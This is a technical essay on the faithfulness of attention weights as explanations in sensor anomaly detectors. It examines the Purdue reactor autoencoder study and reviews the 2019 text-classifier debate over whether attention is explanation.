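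Averaging weights by position in the window (all the first seconds together, all the second seconds together, and so on) removes the information about when a fault occurred. The five-second fault appears in 24 successive windows and passes through every position. The faulty sensor's average weight is therefore between 0.049 and 0.052 at all 20 positions, although single windows contain weights as high as 0.125.

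When weights are normalised over sensors, averaging them over a long recording dilutes the effect of a short fault. In a 300-second recording with one five-second fault, for example, the faulty sensor's weight averages 0.170 over all the windows and the healthy sensors' weights average 0.166. The weights therefore look uniform from the averages alone.

Aligning the weights by clock time preserves more information. In the same example, the faulty seconds average about 0.10 on the time-normalised scale. The healthy second just before the fault averages 0.037 instead of 0.05, because most of the windows that contain it also contain the fault. That dip is a side effect of the normalisation, but an engineer who had learned to look for low weights could mistake it for the start of the fault. Keeping the weights from the individual windows lets the engineer check.

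Some networks run several attention computations, called heads, side by side, and averaging their weights adds another average. A sensor with a weight of 0.35 in one head and 0.05 in another averages 0.20, close to the even share. The heads also normally transform the data in different ways before weighting it, so the designers of the Temporal Fusion Transformer considered ordinary multi-head weights insufficient to indicate a feature's importance. They made all the heads share one transformation and then averaged their weights.

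### Where the weights sit

A weight can refer only to what it multiplies. Qin and colleagues' forecasting network, known as DA-RNN, applies its feature-level weights to raw readings, so its weight for sensor 3 at second 12 refers to that one reading. But the alignment score behind the weight depends on much more:

eₜᵏ = v · tanh(W [hₜ₋₁; sₜ₋₁] + U xᵏ)

Here hₜ₋₁ and sₜ₋₁ are the LSTM's hidden state and memory from the previous second, and xᵏ is sensor k's entire window, so the term U xᵏ is the same at all 20 seconds. A spike in sensor 3 at second 15 can therefore change that sensor's weight at second 3, before the spike happened. The feature-level weights in DA-RNN may help identify the faulty sensor, but they don't reliably show when the fault occurred.

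DA-RNN's time-level weights apply to hidden states, which mix the sensors, so none of the weights corresponds to a particular sensor. The decoder also computes a new set of weights at each of its steps, which gives 20 sets of 20 weights for a 20-second window. A chart with a single curve must show either one of these sets or an average of them.

A recent detector for train doors has the same limitation in a simpler form. In *Cycle-Aware Autoencoder with Cross-Signal Consistency for Railway Door Anomaly Detection*, Bouketta, Niar and colleagues (2026) record five signals each time a door opens and closes, including motor current and whether the door is locked. The network merges the five signals before its LSTM processes them, then computes one weight for each of 256 time steps. If the weights were equal, each would be about 0.004. A high weight may mark the moment when the lock engages, but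 it doesn't show whether the fault is in the lock or the motor. Bouketta and colleagues also stretch or compress every door cycle to 256 steps, so a step represents a fraction of the cycle, not a fixed time in seconds.

*Exploring Interpretable LSTM Neural Networks over Multi-Variable Data* (Guo, Lin and Antulov-Fantulin, 2019) argues that attention over hidden states that mix variables gives a biased measure of a variable's importance. Its forecasting network, IMV-LSTM, modifies the LSTM to keep a separate hidden state for each variable, so that weights refer to individual sensors. The network updates each state from that variable's previous state and new reading.

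The separation is complete only in IMV-Tensor, one of its two versions, where each variable also has its own gates. The network then works like a set of parallel LSTMs that are combined only at the end. In IMV-Full, the gates depend on all the variables, so a spike in sensor 3 can change how much of sensor 5's history the network keeps. A weight on sensor 5's state therefore partly reflects what happened to sensor 3.

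Barić, Fumić and colleagues (2021) note in *Benchmarking Attention-Based Interpretability of Deep Learning in Multivariate Time Series Predictions* that the two networks apply attention in opposite orders. DA-RNN weights the variables first and then the time steps. IMV-LSTM first weights the time steps within each variable to produce one summary per variable, then weights the variables against one another. For six sensors and 20 seconds, IMV-LSTM has six sets of 20 time-level weights and one set of six feature-level weights, and each set sums to 1.

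The order in which a network applies the two kinds of weight determines whether they can be combined. In IMV-LSTM, multiplying a sensor's feature-level weight by one of its time-level weights gives a combined weight for that sensor at that second. With weights of 0.35 and 0.095, the product is 0.033, four times the even share of 1/120. In DA-RNN the product would mean little, because the network has already mixed the sensors by the time it weights the seconds. Even in IMV-LSTM, the product doesn't capture all of the latest second's influence, because the network also passes on each variable's final hidden state alongside its weighted summary.

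IMV-LSTM's feature-level weights have a precise meaning. The network makes a separate forecast from each variable's history, and its final forecast is the average of these, weighted by the feature-level weights. A weight of 0.35 on wind speed means that the forecast based on wind speed counts for 35% of the average. The weights describe a forecast of one target series, such as air pollution, not an anomaly score.

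Weights on the latent code, the compressed version of the whole window, are the hardest to trace to particular sensors or times. Shimillas and colleagues describe how an anomaly in one series can spread into the latent features. In an ordinary Transformer, each latent feature draws on every sensor, so they limited each feature to two sensors at the first layer, partly to make it interpretable. An LSTM encoder like the one in the reactor detector has no such limit. The detector's designers can arrange the attention weights in a grid of 20 seconds by six sensors, but each cell may still depend on all 120 readings.

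### Three meanings of "globally important"

People who interpret attention weights often call a sensor globally important, and they can mean three different things.

Vasili and colleagues call a sensor globally important if it has a high feature-level weight in a given sequence. "Global" here refers to the whole 20-second window, while "local" refers to single seconds with high time-level weights. Barić and colleagues instead call an explanation local if it concerns a single prediction and global if it concerns the model's overall behaviour. By that definition, the reactor detector's feature-level and time-level weights are both local explanations, since each explains one window.

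"Global" can also mean across a dataset, as with the sales forecaster's median weights, which summarize a whole test set. These weights are useful as a baseline but don't explain any particular alarm. A sensor that matters only when it fails will have an unremarkable median weight if failures are rare.

A variable's importance to the model as a whole is a broader claim about how much the trained network relies on it. Guo and colleagues doubted that raw attention weights could show this. They plotted the weights of three variables over the training data of a solar power plant and found it hard to tell from the distributions which variable mattered most, so they had the network learn separate importance values, one per variable, during training.

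Each value in the list is a corrected attention weight averaged over all the training sequences. The correction multiplies a variable's attention weight by the probability that its own forecast gave to the value that followed, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If two variables each have a weight of 0.5 but the first gave the true value three times the probability that the second did, the corrected weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Variables that forecast well therefore get higher values, whereas plain attention weights don't account for forecast accuracy. But the list is the same for every window, so it can't show which sensor was behind a particular alarm.

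An engineer reading an alarm needs to know how important each sensor was within one window. A sensor might have a weight of 0.35 in that window, an average weight of 0.170 over the recording and a low place in the model's general ranking, and all three could be correct.

### High on one kind of weight, low on the other

In the reactor detector, a falsified sensor tends to have a high feature-level weight and low time-level weights. Vasili and colleagues explain that the feature-level weight is high because the sensor is important to the sequence as a whole, while the time-level weights are low because its faulty seconds are less useful for reconstructing the sequence.

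This combination can arise without any such explanation. The two kinds of attention can have separate parameters, so one fault can raise a sensor's score in one and lower it in the other. Suppose a fault raises the sensor's feature-level score from 0 to 1 and lowers its time-level score from 0 to −1 in each of five seconds. If the feature-level weights sum to 1 over sensors and the time-level weights sum to 1 over time, the sensor's feature-level weight is 0.35, about twice the even share. Its time-level weights are 0.022 at the faulty seconds, less than half the even share, and 0.059 at the others. These weights are consistent because the feature-level weight compares the sensor with other sensors, while the time-level weights compare its seconds with one another.

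The two readings can both be true, but that doesn't make either of them faithful. If the weights had moved in the opposite directions, the feature-level weight would have fallen to 0.07 and the time-level weights would have risen to 0.095 at the faulty seconds. An engineer could explain that just as easily by saying that the network treats the sensor as unreliable overall but focuses on the moments when it malfunctions. An explanation that fits either outcome gets little support from the one that occurred. Only a separate check, such as the replacement test, can show whether the flagged sensor raised the anomaly score.

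## A worked reading: the Purdue reactor study

The reactor detector is a good case for trying out these reading rules because Vasili and colleagues inserted the faults themselves, so they knew which readings were false. Their data came from PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University. According to *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026), the university uses it mainly for teaching and as a source of radiation for experiments.

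### Six signals and three sets of faults

Four of the six signals come from monitors that measure radiation at the top of the reactor pool, in the water system, in the control area and in the air of the room. The other two, neutron counts and neutron flux, follow the reactor's power. Vasili and colleagues included them because radiation at the pool rises and falls with power, so a pool reading that is normal at full power would be abnormal when the reactor is producing almost no power. The other three monitors are further from the pool and follow the power much less closely.

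For training, the team joined ten normal runs of about an hour and a half each, from startup to shutdown, into a series of roughly 50,000 seconds. They tried 30 combinations of settings and kept the one with the lowest reconstruction error on held-out normal data. The network has two LSTM layers on each side of a 64-number code. The paper gives the window length as ten seconds in one place and 20 in another, though all the results use 20. The length matters because a ten-second window holds only 60 readings, which the network could in principle copy into the code instead of learning how the signals relate. A 20-second window holds 120 readings, nearly twice the size of the code.

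The test data are 300 seconds of normal operation and three falsified copies of them. In one copy the pool monitor drifts throughout. In another it reads slightly too high from second 150 to second 200. The last copy has spikes in all four radiation monitors, some of them at the same time.

Using copies strengthens the design because each copy differs from the normal recording only in the inserted values, so any change in the weights must come from those values. An operator investigating a real fault has no fault-free recording of the same minutes and would have to compare the weights with those from other normal periods.

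### What the weights did

| Test recording | Feature-level weights | Time-level weights |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | Similar for all six sensors | Similar for all six sensors |
| Pool monitor drifts for 300 seconds | Highest for the pool monitor | About 0.145 for the pool monitor and 0.17 for the others |
| Pool monitor reads high for 50 seconds | Highest for the pool monitor | Lower for the pool monitor during the spike |
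| Overlapping spikes, seconds 180 to 200 | 1.91 for the water monitor, 1.62 for air, 1.17 for the control area, less for the rest | Lower for each falsified monitor while it is false |

In every test, the falsified sensors gained feature-level weight and lost time-level weight. The weights changed gradually as the drift developed. They were nearly even in the first windows, when the false readings were still close to normal. The pool monitor's average weight of 0.145 includes those windows, so its weight must have been lower than that later on.

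In the results, low time-level weights mark the time steps where irregularities occur. The abstract is misleading on this point because it describes time attention as highlighting those steps, which most people would take to mean high weights. An engineer who had read only the abstract and looked for the highest time-level weights would pick out healthy sensors.

Vasili and colleagues take the similar weights on normal data to show that every sensor contributes equally to the reconstruction. That would be surprising for these six signals. Neutron counts should help a network reconstruct both the neutron flux and the pool radiation, while the air monitor is only loosely related to the reactor's power. The weights may be even because training did little to make the attention layers favour any sensor. If so, they are still useful as a baseline, but they don't measure how much the network relies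 on each sensor.

### Which items the time-level weights compare

The time-level weights form a grid of 20 seconds by six sensors, and the paper describes them as a distribution over both sensors and time steps. The paper gives the general equations for additive attention but none for the detector's two attention modules, so it doesn't state which weights sum to 1. The averages from the drift test give some evidence of which ones do.

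| If the weights sum to 1 over | Even share | Expected averages when the pool monitor loses weight |
|---|---|---|
| the six sensors at each second | 0.167 | 0.145 for the pool monitor and 0.171 for each of the others |
| the 20 seconds of each sensor | 0.050 | 0.050 for every sensor |
| all 120 cells | 0.008 | Close to 0.008 for every sensor |

Only the first row fits the reported values. Five weights of 0.17 and one of 0.145 add up to 0.995, which is 1 allowing for rounding. If the weights summed to 1 over time, every sensor's average would be 0.05 regardless of the fault, or 0.1 if the window were ten seconds long.

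The time-level weights are therefore probably normalised across the six sensors at each second. This is an inference from rounded averages, which would be the same if the program applied a softmax over all 120 cells and then multiplied the results by 20. Adding up the six weights at a single second would distinguish these cases, since only weights normalised over sensors must sum to 1 at every second. The softmax call in the Python package published by Vasili and colleagues should also settle the question.

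This would differ from Qin and colleagues' network, which inspired the design and normalises its time-level weights over time. If the weights compare sensors, an engineer reading the heat maps should look for a sensor whose weight is lower than the others' at the same second, then follow it along the time axis to see when the dip begins and ends. A healthy sensor's weight will rise slightly during the fault, from 0.167 to 0.171 in the drift test, only because the faulty sensor's weight has fallen.

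The drop is modest. An average weight of 0.145 is 13% below the even share and about 15% below the weight of a healthy sensor. The pool monitor stands out clearly in the heat map from near the end of the drift, but whether the drop could serve as an alarm depends on how much the weights vary from window to window in normal operation. The paper describes the normal weights as stable but gives no figure for their spread and sets no alarm threshold.

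### The explanation for the opposite directions

Vasili and colleagues acknowledge that high feature-level weights and low time-level weights seem to contradict each other. They describe the low weights as a sign that the network treats the sensor as less reliable and reduces its influence. They reconcile the two by distinguishing a sensor's importance to the whole sequence from the importance of its individual seconds.

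This explanation would be easier to accept if the time-level weights compared the seconds of one sensor, because a sensor with a large weight among the sensors could still have some seconds that counted for less than its others. But if both kinds of weights compare the same six sensors, the drifting pool monitor ranks first for the window as a whole and last, on average, at each of its 20 positions. It is hard to see how both rankings could correctly describe the sensor's importance.

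The conflict may still arise simply because the two modules respond differently to the same fault. If the network multiplies the same part of the code by both weights, a high weight and a low weight partly cancel, so neither alone shows whether the sensor's influence rose or fell. An engineer could find out by changing the pool monitor's readings and measuring how much the reconstruction changes.

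The weights are also harder to interpret because the attention layers act on the code, whose 64 numbers don't correspond to the six sensors, so the network needs a learned step to connect the two. Even so, falsifying the pool monitor changed the weight labelled with its name rather than another sensor's. The labels evidently carry some information about the sensors, at least in this trained network.

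Vasili and colleagues chose where to apply attention by experiment. Attention on the code gave what they call the most promising results, while attention in the encoder or decoder did worse. They don't state how they compared the options or on which data. If they judged them partly by how clearly the weights identified the inserted faults, they used the same faults to choose the design and to evaluate it. The good results would then partly reflect that choice, and a fair test would need new faults.

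### Three faults in one window

The window from second 180 to second 200 has three falsified sensors, and the paper reports their feature-level weights as numbers.

| Sensor | Time falsified | Feature-level weight |
|---|---|---|
| Water monitor | 20 seconds | 1.91 |
| Control-area monitor | about 10 seconds | 1.17 |
| Air monitor | 4 seconds | 1.62 |

Of the six sensors, the three falsified ones have the highest weights. A random ordering would produce that result one time in 20, so it is encouraging but not strong evidence by itself.

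The paper links the highest weight to the longest falsification, but the other two weights don't follow that pattern. The air monitor's readings were false for less than half as long as the control-area monitor's, yet its weight is much larger. The size of the false readings may matter more than their duration. Vasili and colleagues report that the time-level weights are lower when the false reading is higher. Inserting spikes of equal height and different lengths, and then of equal length and different heights, would separate the two effects. Until someone does that, engineers can't reliably use a feature-level weight to estimate how long a fault lasted.

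All three weights are above 1, which is impossible for softmax outputs, so the program may rescale the weights after the softmax, for instance by multiplying them by six so that equal weights would each be 1. The six weights would then sum to 6, leaving a total of 1.30 for the three healthy sensors, or 0.43 each on average. This is consistent with the paper's description of the healthy sensors as having the lowest weights, but other totals would be too, and the weights may not come from a softmax at all.

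The meaning of the control-area monitor's weight of 1.17 depends on the scale. If 1 is the even share, the weight is only 17% above it, even though the sensor's readings were false for half the window. The clean recording is a better baseline than an assumed even share, because comparing the sensor's weight over the same 20 seconds in both recordings would show how much the false readings raised it.

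### The 95% accuracy figure

Vasili and colleagues report that the model misclassified the first three seconds and the last two of the 50-second spike, and they give the detection accuracy as 95%. That figure doesn't obviously follow from the errors. Five misclassified seconds would mean 90% accuracy over the spike, 92% over the 60 seconds for which the paper presents results (145 to 205), and 98% over the full 300 seconds. They would mean 95% only over 100 seconds, which doesn't match any interval in the test.

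An accuracy of about 90% would still be a good result for a spike only slightly outside the normal range, although accuracy overstates a detector's performance on an interval like this one. Because 50 of the 60 seconds are false, labelling every second as false would score 83%. A more useful report would count the false seconds that the weights missed separately from the healthy seconds that they wrongly marked, and would include the other 240 seconds of the recording.

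It would also need a rule for turning weights into labels. The paper doesn't specify how low a time-level weight must be for a second to count as false, and it seems to identify the errors by inspecting the heat maps. A different cut-off could change how many seconds are misclassified at both ends of the spike.

The timing result also describes a review after the event more than a live alarm. For this test, Vasili and colleagues moved the window 20 seconds at a time so that windows didn't overlap. This avoids blurring the edges of the spike by averaging weights across windows. But the spike began at second 150, early in the window that started at second 145, so the network had the next 14 seconds of false readings when it computed a weight for that second. In live operation, the newest second is always the last in the window. The test therefore doesn't show how many seconds of a fault the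 detector needs before the weights change. The drift test doesn't show this either, because the paper doesn't report when the drift first became visible.

### A false reading that kept its normal weight

In the most interesting case, the weights did not mark a false reading. Around second 175 of the recording with overlapping spikes, the pool monitor read slightly too high, but its time-level weight stayed normal. The neutron counts were also high then. Vasili and colleagues conclude that the network treated the combination as normal, since radiation at the pool usually rises with power. Around second 50, when the pool reading was slightly raised without a matching rise in power, its weight was low.

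If this interpretation is right, the weights respond to how the sensors' readings relate, not just to how high each reading is. This matters because the inserted spikes all raise the readings, so a weight that simply fell as a reading rose would produce much of the pattern in the other tests. If the weights did only that, a fixed limit on each monitor might find the same faults without a neural network. Vasili and colleagues reject fixed limits because a normal reading depends on the reactor's power, and the contrast between seconds 50 and 175 is their main evidence that the detector takes this into account.

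There is another possible explanation if the time-level weights do sum to 1 over sensors. This recording also has spikes in the other monitors, and any that occurred at the same seconds would affect the pool monitor's share. Suppose the pool monitor's weight is 0.85 times that of a healthy sensor, as in the drift test, and two other falsified monitors have 0.62 times the weight of a healthy sensor. The weights are then:

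healthy sensors: 1 / (3 + 0.85 + 2 × 0.62) = 0.196 each

pool monitor: 0.85 / 5.09 = 0.167

other two falsified monitors: 0.62 / 5.09 = 0.122 each

The pool monitor's weight would exactly equal the even share, although its alignment score was as low relative to a healthy sensor's as it was during the drift. Comparing its weight with a healthy sensor's would reveal the difference. Rerunning the test with only the pool monitor falsified at second 175 would be more direct.

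Whichever explanation is correct, the weights failed to locate a false reading. The network may have handled the reading reasonably, given what it learned from normal data, but an operator relying on the weights would have trusted a monitor that was wrong. Someone who falsified the pool reading only while the power was rising might also escape notice.

### How far the evidence goes

The study gives good evidence that inserted faults changed the weights of this trained network, and that the changes mostly appeared under the right sensors and at the right times. But the evidence comes from one 300-second recording in one operating mode, which contains only 15 non-overlapping windows, and the pool monitor is the faulty sensor in both single-sensor tests. Vasili and colleagues modelled their artificial spikes on irregular spikes they had seen in the reactor's own radiation readings, but they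 did not test the detector on the real spikes.

The inserted faults are also all false readings. A real radiation leak could raise several monitors together while the power signals stayed normal. If four monitors each fell to 0.85 times the weight of each of the two power signals, each monitor would have a time-level weight of 0.157 and each power signal 0.185. On a heat map, the two signals that had not changed would stand out as much as the four that had. The study therefore does not show whether an operator could tell a faulty instrument from a leak by looking at the weights.

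The paper doesn't establish whether the weights explain an alarm, because it reports no anomaly scores for the test recordings and no alarm threshold. Vasili and colleagues prefer attention to reconstruction errors because of the spread of error between sensors, and also because an abnormal event can cause errors no larger than normal noise. But the network computes its attention weights from the same noisy readings, so the weights might have the same problem. Only a comparison could show which method is less affected.

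The study doesn't rank the sensors by reconstruction error on the same faults, so it can't show that attention locates faults better than reconstruction error does. The team also didn't erase attention weights, replace them with equal ones, or retrain the network from other random starts. Without these tests, the study can't rule out that the weights are useful indicators of a fault but reveal little about what drove the reconstruction.

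Vasili and colleagues planned to study how the number of falsified sensors affects the detector, integrate the detector into the reactor's control system, and find out whether attention can also locate cyberattacks. The group had already used SHAP values to locate replay attacks, in which an attacker plays back old readings in place of current ones, in *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025). In slides for a March 2026 review of microreactor research, Chatzidakis (2026) listed autoencoders for the radiation sensors and explainable AI among the reactor's diagnostic tools. The slides include SHAP as a way to identify the source of false data but do not mention attention weights.

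## What experiments on text models found

The tests missing from the reactor study come from a dispute over text classifiers. In 2019, three pairs of researchers examined whether the words with the largest attention weights determine a model's prediction. They changed the weights in several ways and measured how much the output changed. The papers' results overlap a good deal, though their titles suggest they flatly contradict each other.

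Most of the classifiers in the dispute have the same structure. A bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), a pair of LSTMs that process the text forwards and backwards, produces a hidden state for each word. Additive attention computes a weighted sum of the hidden states, and a final layer turns that sum into a prediction, such as the probability that a film review is positive.

The results matter for sensor autoencoders because many of them also apply attention to LSTM hidden states, each of which mixes many inputs. The comparison is imperfect because a detector passes the weighted sum through a decoder and then computes squared errors, while a text classifier has only one layer between the weighted sum and the output. The detector also trains only on fault-free data, without the labelled examples of every class that a classifier gets.

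### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace assumed that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of how important each input is, and that different weights should produce different predictions. They argued that if very different weights leave the prediction unchanged, those weights explain it just as well as the originals.

To test the first premise, they compared attention with two other measures. One was the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a word's input changes slightly. They held the attention weights fixed while calculating it, so it ignores any effect a word has by changing those weights. The other was the leave-one-out score, the change in the output when they deleted the word and ran the model again. This score includes the effect of changes in the attention weights, and it gave similar results.

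They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. It is the share of word pairs that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship. The table gives average values for one class in each of four tasks.

| Texts and predicted class | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, averaging encoder |
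|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews, negative | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Newsgroup posts, baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Hospital summaries, no diabetes | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Hospital summaries, acute anaemia | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Without ties, a τ of 0.37 means that attention and the gradient rank about two in three pairs of words the same way, compared with one in two by chance. The averaging encoder in the last column processes each word separately, so each item weighted by attention contains information about only one word. Its much higher correlations suggest that the BiLSTM's are low because it mixes information across words, which is how Jain and Wallace explained it. The BiLSTM columns are therefore the relevant ones for an LSTM detector.

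Kendall's τ can understate how well two measures agree on a long text. A film review contains many irrelevant words, and their arbitrary ranking can lower the correlation even if both measures give the highest scores to the same few important words. Jain and Wallace replied that this noise should affect every comparison, yet the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores was on average more than 0.2 higher than attention's correlation with either. They accepted that attention might still agree well with the other measures on the top few words.

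### Shuffled weights and searched-for weights

To test the second premise, Jain and Wallace held a trained model's hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. They first shuffled the weights at random among the words and recalculated the prediction, repeating this 100 times for each text. In many texts the typical change in the prediction was small, even when one word originally had a large weight.

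They then searched for the weights that differed most from the original ones while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of the original, or within 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that don't overlap. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the original ones was close to that maximum.

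"Attention is not Explanation" gives the example of a negative film review in which the original weights highlight the word "waste". The model gave the review a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Shuffling the weights changed the score by a median of only 0.006. The search found weights that highlight "was" instead and give the same score of 0.01. A reader shown a heat map of these weights would reach a different and less plausible conclusion about why the model scored the review as negative.

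The diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output considerably, and the search could not find very different weights that kept it the same. Jain and Wallace suggested that this was because a few words, when present, almost determine the diagnosis. An alarm caused by one badly wrong sensor may resemble this case more than a film review, because a few inputs provide most of the evidence, but only a test on the detector can confirm that.

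### Erasing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, independently asked the narrower question of whether an attention weight reflects the importance of the hidden state it multiplies. In their erasure test, they set one weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and reran the rest of the model. For example, if three items have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, erasing the first leaves the other two with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink in a way that never occurred in training.

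Their main models apply attention to a document's sentences to assign the document to one of five or ten classes, such as star ratings. The encoder is a bidirectional GRU, which is simpler than an LSTM but also carries information along the sequence. For each document, the researchers erased the sentence with the largest weight and, separately, a sentence chosen at random from the others. The table shows how often each erasure changed the predicted class.

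| Dataset | Only erasing the largest weight changed it | Only erasing the random weight changed it | Both did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo questions | 8.7% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 89.6% |
| IMDB film reviews | 12.2% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 84.2% |
| Amazon reviews | 7.6% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 87.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 8.9% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 87.7% |

The largest weight does carry information. On the Yahoo questions, erasing it changed the class 9.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% for a random weight. But in at least 84% of documents, neither erasure changed the class. Serrano and Smith attributed this partly to redundancy, since several sentences in a question about sport may each reveal the topic. They still found it surprising, because these models usually assign weights to ten or fewer sentences.

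A change of class is a coarse measure, so they also compared how far each erasure shifted the predicted probabilities. Erasing the largest weight nearly always had a bigger effect than erasing a random one, but the difference was often close to zero, even when the largest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4. Two weights that differ greatly on a heat map may therefore differ little in influence.

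To test whole rankings, Serrano and Smith erased items from the top of the ranking down until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking by the gradient of the model's decision with respect to each weight, which measures how sensitive the decision is to that weight. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures for more than half the documents. In all 16, it needed fewer erasures than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

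Removing items in order of attention weight usually changed the model's decision sooner than removing them in random order. Even so, the decision often didn't change until most of the items were gone, especially in recurrent models that applied attention to hundreds of individual words. Decisions changed sooner when the encoder mixed each word only with its immediate neighbours, and sooner still when there was no encoder. In models without an encoder, ranking items by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradients, or better. This fits the contrast Jain and Wallace found between the BiLSTM and the averaging encoder.

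Serrano and Smith say they tested only "a relatively low level of interpretability", because they ignored everything before the attention layer. Even if a detector's weight on h₁₂ passed an erasure test, the information in h₁₂ could have come from an earlier second. The low standard makes the poor results more serious, because weights that don't reliably rank the hidden states they multiply are unlikely to rank the original words any better.

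### Whether an explanation has to be the only one

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing. But they objected to the second premise of the case against attention, that different weights should give different predictions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's first argument was that attention weights are not independent of the rest of the model. A trained component computes them, and it learned to do so together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from that component and chose new ones separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's view, the new weights are therefore not an equally good explanation of what the model did. Jain and Wallace had already acknowledged that the attention component might be unlikely to produce them.

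Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one. A two-class classifier reduces a film review, 179 words long on average, to a single number, and many sets of weights can yield the same number. Suppose three hidden states contribute values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Weights of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 give a sum of 0.66, and so do weights of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, although the largest weight is now on a different word. The second set would exist however well the first described the model, so finding it does not show that the first is wrong.

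Jain answered both points in *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (Jain and Wiegreffe, 2023), a joint talk looking back on the dispute. He agreed that the weights belong to the model that computes them, but asked why researchers then display heat maps for a handful of examples. He also agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention shows which of them the model used. That last question is the important one for an operator facing an alarm, because a list of sensors that could have caused the alarm is less useful than knowing which one did.

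### Equal weights and new random starts

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. In the simplest, they trained the same classifier with every attention weight fixed at the same value. If this version performs as well as the original, the task doesn't require attention, and altering the weights can't reveal much about whether attention explains predictions.

On the two news tasks, equal weights lowered the F1 score from 0.942 to 0.934 and from 0.964 to 0.960. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both tasks from their later experiments, commenting that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The score fell more on IMDB reviews, from 0.902 to 0.879, and most on diabetes, from 0.775 to 0.706. Jain and Wallace had also found it hardest on the diabetes task to change the weights without changing a positive prediction.

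A classifier trained with equal weights can adjust its other parameters to compensate. This test therefore shows whether the task requires unequal weights, but a particular trained model may still depend heavily on them. Text classification may also be unusually easy to do without attention. According to *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019), equal weights made little difference to text classification but substantially worsened performance at translation and at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Deng and Hooi's sensor network also detected anomalies less well with equal weights.

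For the second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the classifier from eight random starting points, or seeds, to see how much the attention weights vary when nobody is trying to change them. The weights were surprisingly stable on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of single sentences from film reviews. They varied widely for patients without diabetes, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less remarkable.

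In their joint talk, Jain and Wiegreffe note that large differences in attention weights between seeds, with only small differences in predictions, are a reason not to treat the weights as faithful. However, two equally accurate models could reach the same prediction in different ways, and then faithful weights should differ. The seed test can't distinguish between these possibilities, but its results are a reason for engineers not to transfer a rule for reading the weights from one trained copy of a detector to another.

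### A model trained to have different weights

The third test replaced Jain and Wallace's search with a complete trained model. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second classifier, the adversary, to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. Its training objective was:

difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

A larger λ pushes the weights to differ more. The adversary was far more constrained than a search that treated each text separately, because a single set of parameters had to work for every text.

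The adversaries still had considerable success. On IMDB reviews, one matched the original classifier, with an F1 of 0.906, while its attention weights differed from the original's by an average of 0.41 out of a maximum of 0.69. On diabetes, another matched the original's 0.775 with a difference of 0.41. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention weights are easy to manipulate on most of these tasks, though much less so than Jain and Wallace's method had suggested. In one film review, the earlier search had moved all the weight to a single arbitrary word, while the adversary kept weights above 0.1 on several words.

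It is less clear what the adversary shows about the original model. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) object in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* that changing the training objective produces a different kind of model. Its attention weights could be misleading even if an ordinary classifier's are faithful. The adversary does show that accurate predictions don't guarantee one particular pattern of attention.

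### Passing the weights to a simpler network

In the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter froze the weights from a trained classifier and used them to weight the words in a simpler network, which processes each word on its own and had to classify the texts. If the weights were arbitrary, they should be no more useful than equal weights. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
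|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM classifier | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the simpler network scored higher with the LSTM's weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself. On diabetes, the score rose from 0.404 with equal weights to 0.753 with the LSTM's. The adversary's weights did much worse than the LSTM's, except on anaemia, where they did equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that the LSTM's weights had captured something about the words that the adversary's weights had lost.

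On diabetes, the adversary's weights may have been poor guides partly because the adversary was a poorer model, with an F1 of only 0.690 as a classifier against 0.775 for the original. For this test, Wiegreffe and Pinter used adversaries trained with a larger λ than the ones that had matched the original classifiers on diabetes and IMDB. The IMDB comparison is clearer because that adversary classified as well as the original, scoring 0.905, yet the simpler network scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights.

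The test measures whether the weights mark words that help with the task, but faithfulness requires that the LSTM relied on those words for a given prediction. For example, a weight could highlight "insulin" in a summary because the word is a good sign of diabetes, even though the LSTM had already carried the same information into the hidden states of neighbouring words. The reactor study did not settle this question for its detector's weights either.

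### The case for using attribution methods instead

Bastings and Filippova questioned why researchers were still trying to make attention work as an explanation. They observed that the goal of most papers in the dispute was to find which inputs mattered most to a prediction, usually so that a developer could understand the model. Attribution methods are designed to do this. They asked why researchers don't use gradients directly if gradients are good enough to be the standard for judging attention.

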